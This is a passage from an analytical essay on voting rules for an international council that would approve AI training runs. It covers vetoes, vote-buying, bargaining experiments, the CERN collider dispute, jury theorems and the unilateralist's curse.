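The UN's founders feared that without a veto the organisation could be drawn into war with a great power, as happened in Korea. The Soviet Union missed the votes that authorised the UN's response, so could not veto it, and by the end of 1950 American-led forces under the UN flag were fighting Chinese troops. Since then the UN has not authorised a war against a great power, and no permanent member has left. Nuclear weapons probably did more than the veto to prevent direct wars between the great powers. Vetoes have prevented the Council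 from responding to atrocities in several conflicts.

For AI, this defence is strongest when a council considers raising the cap. If China saw a larger American training run as a threat to its survival and was outvoted, it might sabotage the data centre. A veto would let China stop the run peacefully, though it would cause some delay. The defence also applies to a cut that a great power would resist by force. But it does not justify letting one member stop routine inspections or block corrections that keep the cap at the level of capability everyone originally accepted.

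### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be the caps that the United States and China were willing to accept. If those caps differed by a factor of two or three, giving each country a veto could cause deadlock only over a narrow range. If they differed by a factor of 1,000, reducing the number of other veto players would hardly help. Governments might misstate their preferences to bargain for better terms, so negotiators would need to see how they responded to specific proposals and new safety evidence.

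Researchers could also measure how quickly better training methods would weaken the cap. Each year, inspectors could use the best permitted methods to train models to the same level on a fixed set of tests, and record how much compute they needed. If that amount barely fell while restrictions on research were in force, an occasional deadlock would matter little. If it kept falling threefold or more each year, the council would need to lower the cap often or have it adjust automatically.

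Governments could then test whether they can make such changes on time. They might start with a threshold for reporting training runs and agree to revise it every year by consensus. Repeated failure would be strong evidence against using the same rule for the cap. Success would be weaker evidence in its favor, since reporting a run is a much smaller sacrifice for a country than giving it up.

Researchers could also test whether vetoes cause paralysis by comparing how quickly members of past agreements tightened numerical limits after new evidence of danger. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals would be a good case to include. It lets a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits for every party, provided that majorities of both developed and developing countries agree. Comparing it with agreements that need everyone's consent would reveal more about an AI cap than counting vetoes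 does, especially if researchers also checked whether the parties obeyed the tighter limits.

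## Whether vetoes are traded for concessions

A state that can block a scale-up can agree to let it proceed in exchange for money, chips, access to the finished model or a favour on an unrelated matter. Such deals could break many deadlocks, but they could also lead a council to approve a training run, safe or not, because the run's backers had compensated the objectors.

### The price of a vote

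Suppose A asks the five-member council to approve a larger run. In illustrative units, A would gain 100 from the run and B would gain 10, while C would lose 5, D 15 and E 20, mostly because of the risks they would bear. Gains total 110 and losses 40, so the council as a whole would be better off by 70.

If states can't pay each other, only A and B vote yes, and the run fails even under a three-of-five rule. If they can, A and B need to buy only one more vote under that rule, and C's is the cheapest at 5. C might ask for more, but not much above 15, because A and B could buy D's vote at that price instead. Once they have C's vote, they don't need D or E, which bear a combined loss of 35 without compensation.

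Under unanimity, A and B must pay C, D and E at least 40 in total. But nobody can replace E's vote, so E can demand far more than its loss. If C and D settled for 5 and 15, E could demand up to 90, which would leave A and B with no gain. If C and D held out too and all three insisted on 40 each, the total of 120 would be more than the run was worth to A and B. The run would then not be approved, even though another division would have benefited everyone. B could also threaten to vote no unless A paid it, even though B wants the run. Hold-outs would have even more power if a refusal could shut down chips already in use, as some of the hardware designs described earlier would allow.

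Now suppose the run is more dangerous, and D and E would lose 60 and 80. The losses come to 145, which is 35 more than the gains.

| Votes needed | Least A and B must pay, original losses | Losses left uncompensated | Least A and B must pay, higher losses | Losses left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 5 | 35 | 5 | 140 |
| Four | 20 | 20 | 65 | 80 |
| Five | 40 | 0 | 145, so the run fails | 0 |

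The harmful run passes under the three-of-five rule at the same price as before, and it also passes under the four-of-five rule, so only unanimity blocks it. Payments therefore make majority voting more dangerous in this example, because C would have voted no without them. Under unanimity, payments allow only runs whose gains cover everyone's losses, provided each state judges its own loss correctly.

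### Bargaining with one veto player

The standard model of this kind of bargaining comes from a 1989 paper by David Baron and John Ferejohn. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of laboratory work, describes the model. A committee of n members has a sum of money to divide, and a proposal needs q votes to pass. A randomly chosen member proposes a division. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks to a fraction δ of its previous size, and the committee again picks a proposer at random.

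If n members are dividing a sum that shrinks to a fraction δ of its size after each failed vote, a member who rejects an offer can expect an average share of what remains, or δ/n of the original sum. A proposer who needs q votes therefore offers exactly that share to q − 1 others, keeps the rest and gives the remaining members nothing. With three members and a 10% loss after each failed vote, a proposer under majority rule keeps 70% and gives one other member 30%. Under unanimity, the proposer keeps 40% and gives the other two 30% each. In theory the first proposal always passes, because everyone can work out that waiting won't bring a better offer.

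Eyal Winter extended the model to committees where some members have a veto. Sung (2007), in *Experimental Economic Approaches on Trade Negotiations*, gives the equations for three members who decide by majority, when one of them must be part of that majority. Let v be the veto player's expected share and w the expected share of each of the others:

v = (1/3)(1 − δw) + (2/3)δv

w = (1/3)(1 − δv) + (1/6)δw

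A third of the time the veto player makes the proposal, buys one vote for δw and keeps the rest. The rest of the time someone else proposes and has to give the veto player δv. The second equation describes an ordinary member, who proposes a third of the time and has a one-in-six chance of being the partner the veto player chooses. Solving the two gives

v = (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ).

If half the money disappears after each failed proposal, the veto player can expect 43% of it. If only 5% disappears, the expected share is 84%, and it approaches 100% as the loss from delay approaches zero. Winter's *Voting And Vetoing* (1994 working paper, published in 1996) states the extreme result, in which members without a veto get nothing. Winter also studied deadlines and adding members without vetoes as ways to reduce the veto player's power.

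A veto is therefore worth most when few members hold one and members lose little by waiting. If only A and B had vetoes, they would be in a strong position to extract concessions from C, D and E. Under unanimity, all five would have the same bargaining power, and the model predicts a nearly equal split. The model probably understates what E could get from A, because it assumes that delay hurts everyone equally. E loses little if a run starts a year late, while A may have billions of dollars' worth of chips sitting idle.

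### What happened in the laboratory

In *Veto power in committees* (2010), Kagel, Sung and Winter tested the theory with students. According to Sung, who used the same data, the students came from economics classes at Ohio State University and bargained over $30 in groups of three. In some sessions, one member of each group had a veto and kept that role throughout. The money shrank by 5% or 50% after a failed proposal. Each session had ten rounds with changing groups, and the experimenters paid students their earnings from one randomly chosen round, plus $8 for taking part.

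Groups with a veto player took longer to agree, contrary to the theory, and the delays were longest when only 5% was at stake. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* attributes most of the difference to members without a veto, whose proposals often failed the first time. Veto players got the largest shares, though smaller than the model predicts, and the other members were more willing to compromise. Sung found that the weaker members tried to cooperate against the veto player, with little success.

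Sung also compared these groups with others in which two members had five votes each and the third had one. The extra votes caused no additional delay. Sung suggests grouping countries in trade talks so that each group resembles a player with several votes. But any two of the three members could pass a proposal, so the extra votes gave nobody more real power. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about a weighted council in which A's votes amount to a veto.

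In Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, 48 students at Oxford divided £20 in groups of three over 15 periods, losing 10% after each failed proposal. Half of them used majority rule and half used unanimity, which gave every member a veto. Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity.

Some of that gap is unavoidable, because three people are less likely to agree than two. But individual members were also more demanding under unanimity. When offered the minimum share they should accept in theory, they rejected it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg attribute this to the risk, absent when a member has a veto, that someone who votes no will get nothing from the next proposal.

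Holding out gained these members very little. In the 22 cases where a rejection under unanimity led to another round, the average offer rose from 28% of £20 to 32% of £18, or from £5.60 to £5.76, while the group lost £2. However, unanimity did protect members from being left out. Almost every proposal under unanimity gave each member at least 30%, whereas under majority rule more than three-quarters of proposals in the last ten periods gave one member nothing.

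Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that larger groups rejected more proposals under both majority and unanimity rule. Unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in both small and large groups, and the difference did not grow with group size, although they had expected it to.

Members in these experiments could not talk to each other, and discussion can change the outcome. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman found that free discussion greatly reduced delay under unanimity, where members mostly wrote to the whole group about fairness. Under majority rule, they sent private messages naming the smallest share they would accept, and proposers picked the partners who asked for the least. But when Anna Merkel and Vanberg made each second of talk raise the chance that bargaining would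 break down, unanimity led to longer discussions and more breakdowns. A council of governments would have plenty of opportunity to talk, but the delay would fall on A.

Delay can also be useful. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023) studied groups dividing a sum that might grow if they waited. In theory, members may settle too early under majority rule, because each worries about being left out of a later deal, but not under unanimity. The experiment supported this. A year of safety research might increase the value of a scale-up, and C would have less reason to sell its vote early if A needed that vote to go ahead.

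In these experiments, students divide a known sum of money and don't risk approving something dangerous, so the results are better evidence about hold-outs and delay than about whether a council would make good decisions.

### How CERN got its collider

Germany and Britain held up CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator, for almost six months in 1994. Neither had a formal veto, because two-thirds of CERN's member states could approve a programme. But in April the CERN Council had resolved, with 18 states in favour and one abstaining, to seek approval of the project and its financing "by general consensus" (CERN, 1994). It hoped to decide by mid-year.

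On 24 June the Council's president, Hubert Curien, called for votes from the states that were ready. Seventeen of the 19 voted yes (CERN, 1994). Germany and Britain said they were committed to the project but needed more time. Five of the 17 still needed their governments' confirmation, which left 12 firm votes, one short of two-thirds. The Council kept the session open so that the others could vote later.

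The dispute was mainly about money. On 18 July a British minister, Baroness Blatch, told the House of Lords that Britain wanted CERN's host states, France and Switzerland, to pay extra. She also complained that ten countries that together paid 8% of CERN's funds could vote for higher spending, according to Hansard (1994), the record of Parliament. In October, Down To Earth's *Breaks in particle accelerator* (1994) reported that Germany and Britain wanted the hosts to contribute an additional 10% of the project's $2.02 billion cost, and that the hosts were refusing. In late November Britain was still asking for this payment and for tight cost controls, according to a written answer in Hansard (1994).

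Germany may have had technical doubts too. In *The LHC Timeline* (Maiani and Bonolis, 2017), Luciano Maiani, then an Italian delegate to the Council, guesses that the head of DESY, Germany's particle physics laboratory, did not expect the magnets to work. Each magnet had to guide two beams travelling in opposite directions. CERN had successfully tested a 10-metre prototype in April, two months before Germany declined to vote, though the final magnets were to be about 14 metres long.

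The Council approved the collider by consensus on 16 December, 25 weeks after the June vote. CERN (1994) and *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge* (Foà, 1995), an article by CERN's research director, describe the terms.

| Issue | What the Council agreed |
|---|---|
| Host states | France and Switzerland would pay about 200 million Swiss francs extra |
| Cost control | No inflation adjustment to members' dues until 1998, then 1% a year |
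| Voting on budgets | Approval would need a majority of states that together paid 70% of the budget |
| German dues | Germany's reduced share, granted after reunification, would stay at 22.5% until the end of 1998 |

The hosts' payment came to a little under 8% of the collider's cost, so Germany and Britain got most of what they had asked for. They had also used the Council's wish for consensus to obtain the new voting rule, which may have been worth more. Together they paid over a third of the budget, so the rule gave them a formal joint veto over any annual budget.

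To fit the smaller budget, CERN agreed to build the machine without a third of its main magnets and add them by 2008. Maiani recalls that many people thought this design could not be built. CERN Courier's *Early days* (2008), based on a talk about the project, says it "would have been a terrible thing to do". This plan let the Council approve the project while CERN looked for money elsewhere. By December 1996, Japan, Russia, India and Canada had promised contributions, and negotiators had agreed on another $530 million from the United States. The Council then decided to build the whole collider in one stage.

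By then, however, Germany had sought to renegotiate. In August 1996 it asked to pay less, and it later threatened to leave CERN and rejoin on different terms. The other members refused to make another exception for Germany, but they cut everyone's dues by 7.5% in 1997, with the cut rising to 9.3% from 2001, according to CERN (1996). Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now* (1997) quotes CERN's head, Christopher Llewellyn Smith, saying that outvoting Germany and Britain "wouldn't lead to a stable solution". The Dutch delegate warned that the new plan left no money for unexpected problems.

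The delay was short for a project that CERN's physicists had been discussing since 1984, and the members got their collider. But their concessions made the original plan technically worse and later removed its financial margin for error. If states bargained over an AI training run in the same way, A might win their votes by spending less on safety tests.

### A veto on sanctions and a dispute over gas

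In 2025 Slovakia used its veto over one EU decision to bargain over another. The European Commission had proposed an eighteenth package of sanctions on Russia, which needed every government's consent. It had also proposed ending imports of Russian gas by the end of 2027, which needed only a qualified majority. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, objected mainly to the gas plan, but Slovakia couldn't block that alone, so it blocked the sanctions.

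The Commission responded with written assurances about what would happen if gas ran short or prices rose sharply. Fico called them inadequate but lifted the veto in July, and the EU adopted the sanctions on the 18th. EU governments still passed the gas law in January 2026, with Slovakia voting against it. The veto delayed the sanctions by several weeks and won Slovakia fairly modest concessions.

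A voting rule for the cap could create the same opportunity. If E wanted lower tariffs from A, it could refuse to approve A's run until A lowered them, even if E thought the run was safe.

### Compensation and safety

Supporters of trading vetoes for concessions argue that states bearing a risk should get something for it, and that if the state proposing a training run can't afford to compensate them, the run probably isn't worth the danger. Anesi and Bowen's *Policy Experimentation in Committees* offers some theoretical support. In its model, a committee repeatedly chooses between a safe policy and a risky reform, and generally chooses inefficiently if members can't redistribute the gains. When nobody has a veto, even small transfers allow the best amount of experimentation, but a committee with veto players needs larger ones. This suggests that if states insist on vetoes, banning payments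 between them could block scale-ups that would benefit everyone.

Having to compensate everyone can also give a developer's government a reason to reduce the risk. Suppose the original losses of 5, 15 and 20 come entirely from the chance of an accident, and A could halve that chance by spending 12 on extra tests. Under unanimity, the tests would cut the minimum compensation from 40 to 20, saving A more than they cost. Under the three-of-five rule, A would save only 2.5 on C's vote, and might skip the tests unless it was worried about its own safety. The incentive is weaker if E demands as much as A can afford, because E may then take most of the savings.

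The objection to trading vetoes for concessions is that a state can sell its vote without believing the run is safe. Suppose state E thinks a run has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that would cost it 1,000. Its expected loss is 20, so it accepts a payment of 20 to vote yes. The chance of disaster is still 2%, but the public record now shows a unanimous council. The payment would also go to E's government, which might not spend it on the people in danger, and no payment could compensate people the disaster killed.

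Payments can change the policy as well as the vote. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes a study in which three members with different preferences chose a policy, sometimes with money to share out. Proposals passed more easily when there was money, and the members were usually better off overall. But the policy moved away from the middle member's choice and towards one of the extremes, as theory had predicted. In the AI council, A could pay C to accept a much higher cap than C would otherwise support.

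Trading votes for conditions that make a run less dangerous, such as a checkpoint halfway through or access for E's own inspectors, would be safer. The council could also set compensation in advance by formula and pay it to every member after an approved run, however each had voted, so that E could not get more by holding out. But a generous formula would give every member a reason to approve runs, so payments would have to stay close to expected losses.

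### Telling a sincere objection from a bargaining one

A state that accepts money for its vote may still have objected sincerely. In the original example, E really would lose 20, so it could reasonably vote yes in return for that much. A better test of sincerity is how the state's price changes. If new safety tests halve the estimated risk and E's demand falls from 20 to 10, E is probably asking for compensation. If its demand rises whenever the run becomes more valuable to A, E is probably bargaining for a share of A's profits.

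The council could collect this evidence by requiring members to publish every demand they made in return for a vote. It could also ask each government for a sealed estimate of the risk before negotiations began. A government might exaggerate the risk, but doing so repeatedly would be harder if independent experts compared its estimates across similar runs, including runs by its allies and its own companies. Slovakia had supported seventeen earlier packages of sanctions on Russia, which made it easier to see that its objection to the eighteenth was about gas.

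Offering to fix the stated problem, with no other concession, would also help show whether an objection is sincere. If E says it is worried about stolen model weights, A could let E's experts test the security of A's data centre. A sincere government should become more willing to approve the run if the tests go well, though it may have other worries. If E raises a new objection every time A answers the last one, and drops them all when A lowers its tariffs, the other members can be fairly confident that E was bargaining.

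Germany's reasons for agreeing in the collider dispute are less clear. It continued to withhold its agreement after the successful magnet test in April and agreed once it had better financial terms, which suggests that money mattered more than engineering. But CERN also successfully tested a string of the magnets in December 1994, the month Germany agreed, so that result may also have influenced the decision. An AI council could avoid this ambiguity by having members say, before anyone made a financial offer, whether new test results had changed their votes.

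## Whether the vote measures safety or interests

A voting rule can reduce mistakes about safety only if members' votes carry some information about safety. If governments disagree about how likely a training run is to cause a disaster, they disagree about a fact, and combining their judgments may bring the council closer to the truth. If they agree about the risk but expect to share the gains and dangers unequally, the vote settles whose interests prevail, and the result is a poor guide to whether the system is safe.

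The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a group can judge accurately only when a question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the group decides. The question of whether a system will stay under its developer's control has such an answer, even if nobody knows it yet. Whether A's run should go ahead also depends on what each state values. In the earlier example, A would accept a risk of up to 10% and E only 0.1%, so they could vote differently even if both read the evidence correctly. A council could make its votes more informative by asking a narrower question, such as whether the risk is below 1%.

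### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a group's judgment comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Condorcet's theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every member has the same chance p of being right, that p is above one half, and that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. With an odd number of members n, the chance that a majority is right is the sum of

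C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from n. This chance rises as the group grows and approaches 100%. The members behave like repeated tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth, and with enough tosses the truth almost always gets more than half.

Suppose each state in the five-member council has a 70% chance of judging a system correctly, whether the system is safe or unsafe. If each votes on its own judgment, the error rates are as follows.

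| Votes needed to approve | Chance of approving an unsafe system | Chance of refusing a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Four | 3.1% | 47.2% |
| Five | 0.2% | 83.2% |

A single state would make either mistake 30% of the time, so a simple majority makes both less likely. Unanimity almost eliminates false approvals, because all five states would have to miss the danger, but it also blocks most safe systems. The difference between the two rules grows with the size of the council. With 25 members, a simple majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time, while a unanimous council would approve a safe system about once in 7,500 votes.

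The best rule depends on how many systems are unsafe and how much each mistake costs. Suppose one candidate in ten is unsafe and a false approval costs L times as much as a false refusal. The expected cost of a rule is then

0.1 × L × (false approval rate) + 0.9 × (false refusal rate).

Unanimity is better than simple majority once L exceeds about 37. But the four-of-five rule is better than both when L is between 21 and 114, so a council that compared only unanimity and simple majority could choose unanimity when four-of-five would be better.

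Even a unanimous yes leaves a 0.16% chance that the system is unsafe. If L is above about 620, that chance is too high, and the council should refuse every request until it has better evidence. If each member were right 90% of the time, the limit on L would rise to about 530,000. Improving the tests could therefore matter much more than changing the voting rule when a catastrophe is possible.

### Shared tests and shared blind spots

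These figures depend heavily on members making mistakes independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) call this assumption "notoriously violated". Secret ballots don't fix the problem, because voters who never speak to each other may still rely on the same evidence. If all five governments read the same test report from a developer, and the tests missed a dangerous ability, all five would probably make the same mistake.

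A small shared blind spot can remove most of unanimity's protection. Suppose 5% of unsafe systems pass every test that any member uses, so all five states vote yes. The states judge the other 95% independently and slightly more accurately than before, so each state still correctly rejects 70% of unsafe systems overall. Under unanimity, false approvals rise from 0.2% to 5.1%, about 21 times as many. Under simple majority, they stay at about 16%. After a unanimous yes, there is now a 3.3% chance that the system is unsafe, and the highest L at which the council should act on the vote falls from about 620 to about 30.

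Adding members can't reduce false approvals below 5% in this example, because the new members would have the same blind spot. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a more modest theorem that allows for misleading evidence. Under it, larger groups still do better than small ones, but even a very large group can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the group can be only "as good as the facts" in front of it. A council that votes before training starts would also face questions that no available evidence could settle.

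The theorem's assumption of equal ability matters too. If A, B and C were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right 89.6% of the time. Adding D and E, if they lacked expertise and voted at random, would lower this to 82.4%. Since D and E share the danger, giving them access to independent experts would be better than excluding them.

The common evaluation framework and shared repository of results promised in the Paris declaration would give poorly informed states much better evidence, but states that relied on them alone would tend to make the same mistakes. A council could reduce this risk by paying two or three teams to test each system by different methods, and by keeping each team's results from the others until all had reported.

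### Voting against one's own evidence

A government that cares only about safety may still have a reason to vote against its own evidence. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks found that sincere voting need not be rational even when every member wants the same outcome. A vote changes the result only when the other votes are evenly enough balanced, so a careful voter will consider what that balance implies about the other voters' evidence.

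In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can affect the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. In that case the others have probably seen evidence of guilt, so the juror may trust them and vote guilty too. If several jurors reason this way, the jury can convict someone most of its members privately thought innocent.

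In a council that needs unanimity to approve a run, a yes vote is like a juror's vote to convict, and approving a dangerous run is like convicting an innocent person. If E's tests show a danger, E may reason that its vote matters only if A, B, C and D all vote yes. E may then conclude that four reassuring results outweigh its one worrying result, and vote yes.

Suppose five members are each right 70% of the time, safe and unsafe systems are equally common, and approving an unsafe system is as bad as rejecting a safe one. A member whose tests indicate danger will then vote yes about 58% of the time. It won't always vote yes, because if every worried member did, the others' votes would carry no information about safety, and it would do better to trust its own tests.

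| Rule and behaviour | False approval | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, members vote on their own evidence | 0.2% | 83.2% |
| Unanimity, members vote strategically | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Simple majority | 16.3% | 16.3% |

Strategic voting makes unanimity worse than simple majority on both kinds of error, including the kind a veto is meant to prevent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also showed that as a jury grows, the probability of a mistake approaches zero under rules that require a fixed share of votes short of unanimity, but not under unanimity.

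This result depends on the stakes, though. If one system in ten is unsafe and L is above 114, one worrying finding should outweigh four reassuring ones. E then has no reason to ignore its evidence, because blocking the run is right even when every other state is reassured. Governments that consider false approvals catastrophic should therefore vote sincerely under unanimity. Governments are more likely to disregard their own evidence if they treat the run as an ordinary commercial risk or assume that the other states have looked more carefully.

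Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in laboratory groups of three and six. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) reports that people in this experiment voted against their own evidence under unanimity, as the theory predicted, and that this gave better decisions than sincere voting would have. But contrary to the theory's prediction, unanimous groups did not convict the innocent more often than majority groups.

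### Straw polls and hidden test results

Members of a real council would talk before voting. Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added limited communication to the jury model and found conditions under which jurors vote sincerely. Under those conditions, unanimity leads to fewer costly mistakes than any other rule. Coughlan reached the same conclusion for trials in which a split vote can lead to a mistrial and a new trial. An AI council could imitate this by ordering more tests after a divided vote and then voting again.

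Coughlan's answer is to have members take a non-binding straw poll in which each can reveal its evidence. If they would all make the same choice after seeing all the evidence, they have no reason to lie, and any voting rule works. But Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, show that if some members are known to be more cautious than others, no rule can guarantee that every member will reveal its evidence truthfully.

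Suppose three states each have one test result. C and D are cautious and will approve A's run only if all three results are reassuring. A will approve it if at least one is. A's own result is worrying, and it is deciding whether to lie about it. Under unanimity, lying changes the outcome only if C and D both have reassuring results, and in that case A wants the run to go ahead. If their results are also worrying, A can still vote no, so it loses nothing by lying.

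Majority rule can make lying risky if states don't know how cautious the others are. If C and D turned out to be as permissive as A, and both had worrying results, A's false report would lead them to approve a run that nobody would want if they knew the truth. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that this uncertainty can support honest reporting under majority rule but not under unanimity. In their example, if results are right 70% of the time, honest reporting requires the chance that any given state is cautious to be between about 43% and 57%. If results are right 90% of the time, the range widens to 26% to 74%.

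Governments would rarely be so uncertain about one another. Everyone would know that A wanted its own run approved, so neither rule would reliably make A reveal bad results. This is a serious problem for a council in which A's developer holds most of the evidence. Direct access for inspectors, as in the MIRI draft, would help more than asking A to report honestly. The theory also suggests that making every state declare its interests before the discussion has a drawback, because states that know one another's biases have more reason to slant their reports.

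In laboratory experiments, people share information more readily than this theory implies. Bouton and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv, in which letting people talk before voting greatly reduced the effect of the voting rule. The participants had much less at stake than a government protecting a national industry would have.

### Majority rule with a veto

Under unanimity, a state with mild doubts must either block a run or hide its doubts. Laurent Bouton, Aniol Llorente-Saguer and Frédéric Malherbe propose to fix this by letting each member choose yes, no or veto. A proposal passes if more members vote yes than no and nobody vetoes it. D could then vote no over one weak warning sign without stopping A's run, and keep its veto for strong evidence of danger.

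*Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) proves that majority rules with veto power are better for everyone than the usual unanimity rules. In the symmetric example above, the members could vote yes or no according to their evidence and never use the veto. They would be wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with about 33% for strategic voters under unanimity.

The same researchers tested the idea by having groups guess whether a hidden state was red or blue. Each person saw a private clue, everyone voted at once without talking, and the whole group earned a reward if its decision was correct. Red was the status quo, so choosing blue meant approving a change. When all clues were equally informative, groups using majority rule with a veto made about a third as many mistakes as those using unanimity, mainly because they rejected fewer good changes.

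The rules performed about equally well when one red clue was strong enough to outweigh all the blue ones. An AI council would be in that position if a single warning justified refusing a run, as it does in the earlier example when L is above 114. The new rule would therefore help most with runs whose risks were serious but not catastrophic.

In an article for the World Economic Forum (2015), the same researchers recommend what they call unanimity with constructive abstention. A proposal passes if nobody votes no and more members vote yes than abstain. This rule differs from their other one only in its labels, but those may matter to inexperienced voters, who tend to choose the option whose name matches their opinion. The EU's version uses different thresholds for abstentions.

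The theory assumes that most members want the same outcome. Some may prefer the status quo for private reasons, but Bouton and colleagues find that this doesn't change how the three-way vote compares with unanimity. Under either rule, B could veto all of A's runs to hold back a rival. The three-way vote helps sincere states express doubt, but it doesn't prevent B from using its veto this way.

### When one state can act alone

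Without a council, any state or company with enough chips can start a training run on its own judgment. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this leads to harmful actions too often, even when everyone means well. If several people can each take an action that affects all of them, the one who most overestimates its value is most likely to go ahead.

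Suppose a run would do 10 units of harm overall, and five well-meaning states estimate its value at −25, −16, −10, −5 and +2. If any state can proceed alone, the most optimistic one starts the run, although the other four are right to oppose it. Now suppose another run's true value is +10, and the estimates are −2, +5, +10, +16 and +25. If any state can veto it, the most pessimistic one stops a run that would have helped everyone. A majority vote follows the middle estimate, which is correct in both examples.

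In the 70% example, the chance that at least one of five states wrongly considers an unsafe system safe is 83.2%. A council that requires unanimity refuses safe systems at the same rate. Fewer states are able to train frontier AI, but the problem remains. If only A and B could train the system, each acted on its own judgment, and the system were unsafe, there would be a 51% chance that at least one of them would start the run.

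In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding less. Bostrom and colleagues likewise propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage states from acting alone. State A could follow it by discussing the evidence with the other states, becoming more sceptical of its own optimistic estimate, or accepting the group's decision even if it remained unconvinced.

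Critics answer that people acting alone, such as dissidents and inventors, have often been right to defy majority opinion. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to Bostrom and colleagues, points out that they concede history doesn't clearly support their principle. But most of the mistakes made by dissidents and inventors harmed few people or were reversible. The objection is therefore stronger for ordinary AI research that a cautious majority might want to stop than for a training run that could cause a global catastrophe.

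A council could also recreate the curse by letting a developer resubmit a rejected system repeatedly. If A submitted the same unsafe system ten times, and the members judged it afresh each time, a simple majority would approve it at least once about 83% of the time. Unanimity would reduce this to 2.4%, while a safe system would still win approval within ten attempts about 84% of the time. A strict rule therefore has a considerable advantage if the council gathers new evidence between votes and the developer can wait.

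### How states vote in technical bodies

International bodies that vote on scientific questions offer some evidence about whether governments would judge AI systems on their merits. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body that sets food standards, is a useful comparison because its members vote on safety limits that experts have already assessed. In 2012 it considered residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. A joint expert committee of two UN agencies had found the proposed limits safe, and the commission adopted them by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions.

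The United States, whose farmers used the drug, supported the limits. The EU and China, which banned it, opposed them. Similar interests divided the commission in 1995, when it approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. If governments had only been judging the same expert evidence independently, exporters of the treated meat would have had no particular reason to vote the same way. But the EU also disputed the evidence and had consumers who objected to the drugs, so trade can't explain every vote.

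The International Whaling Commission is a clearer case of values overriding scientific advice. In 1993 it declined to adopt its Scientific Committee's unanimously recommended method for calculating safe catch limits. The committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. Many of the governments that rejected the method opposed commercial whaling whether or not it was sustainable, so a better estimate of whale numbers would not have changed their votes.

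EU governments disagree over genetically modified crops even though they all receive the same opinion from the European Food Safety Authority, and several have voted the same way on one crop after another. On the IAEA Board, Russia and China have opposed recent resolutions criticising Iran, although all members see the same inspectors' reports.

Allies can also vote alike because they share intelligence or use the same laboratories, and so tend to reach the same conclusions and make the same mistakes. Agreement within an alliance therefore doesn't prove that its members are following orders, though ten allied votes may still contain little more information than one.

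Governments have sometimes responded to evidence on a difficult subject. After scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected, parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to tighten its limits in 1990 and again in 1992. But chemical companies were by then developing substitutes, which made the tighter limits cheaper to meet. It is less clear that evidence would move governments whose main industries had no substitute.

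Famous disputes are unrepresentative because technical bodies settle most questions by consensus, with no split vote to study. Those consensus decisions may be the better comparison for routine decisions about AI, such as how to report a training run. Approving a frontier run would be more like the ractopamine vote, with large commercial interests on both sides and less agreement among experts.

### Interested votes and suspicious unanimity

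A council's vote could still be informative if only some members voted according to their interests. Suppose A always votes for its own run, B always votes against it, and C, D and E judge independently and are each right 70% of the time. Alternatively, suppose A and B both want the cap raised and always vote yes.

| Votes needed | A always yes, B always no | A and B always yes |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 21.6% false approval, 21.6% false refusal | 65.7% false approval, 2.7% false refusal |
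| Four | 2.7% false approval, 65.7% false refusal | 21.6% false approval, 21.6% false refusal |
| Five | 0% false approval, 100% false refusal | 2.7% false approval, 65.7% false refusal |

If A and B are rivals, unanimity blocks every run, which prevents accidents but also progress. If they are on the same side, under simple majority they can approve most unsafe systems with the vote of one mistaken partner. The four-of-five rule works tolerably in both cases, but it fails if each rival also has an ally among the members, because two members then always vote no.

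Payments for votes would create a different problem, since a unanimous yes might mean that A had bought everyone's support. *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper on collective judgment, argues that an honest panel and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when they are unanimous. The paper uses this to explain why the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, acquitted a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict, since even one dissent would have been evidence that the judges were still free to disagree.

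A similar calculation for the five-member council shows that a unanimous yes vote can be weaker evidence of safety than a split vote. Suppose one system in ten is unsafe and there is a 10% chance that A has secured every vote in advance. Otherwise, the members judge independently. The chance that the system is unsafe is 4.3% after five yes votes, but 0.9% after four yes votes and one no, because the no vote rules out the possibility that A secured every vote.

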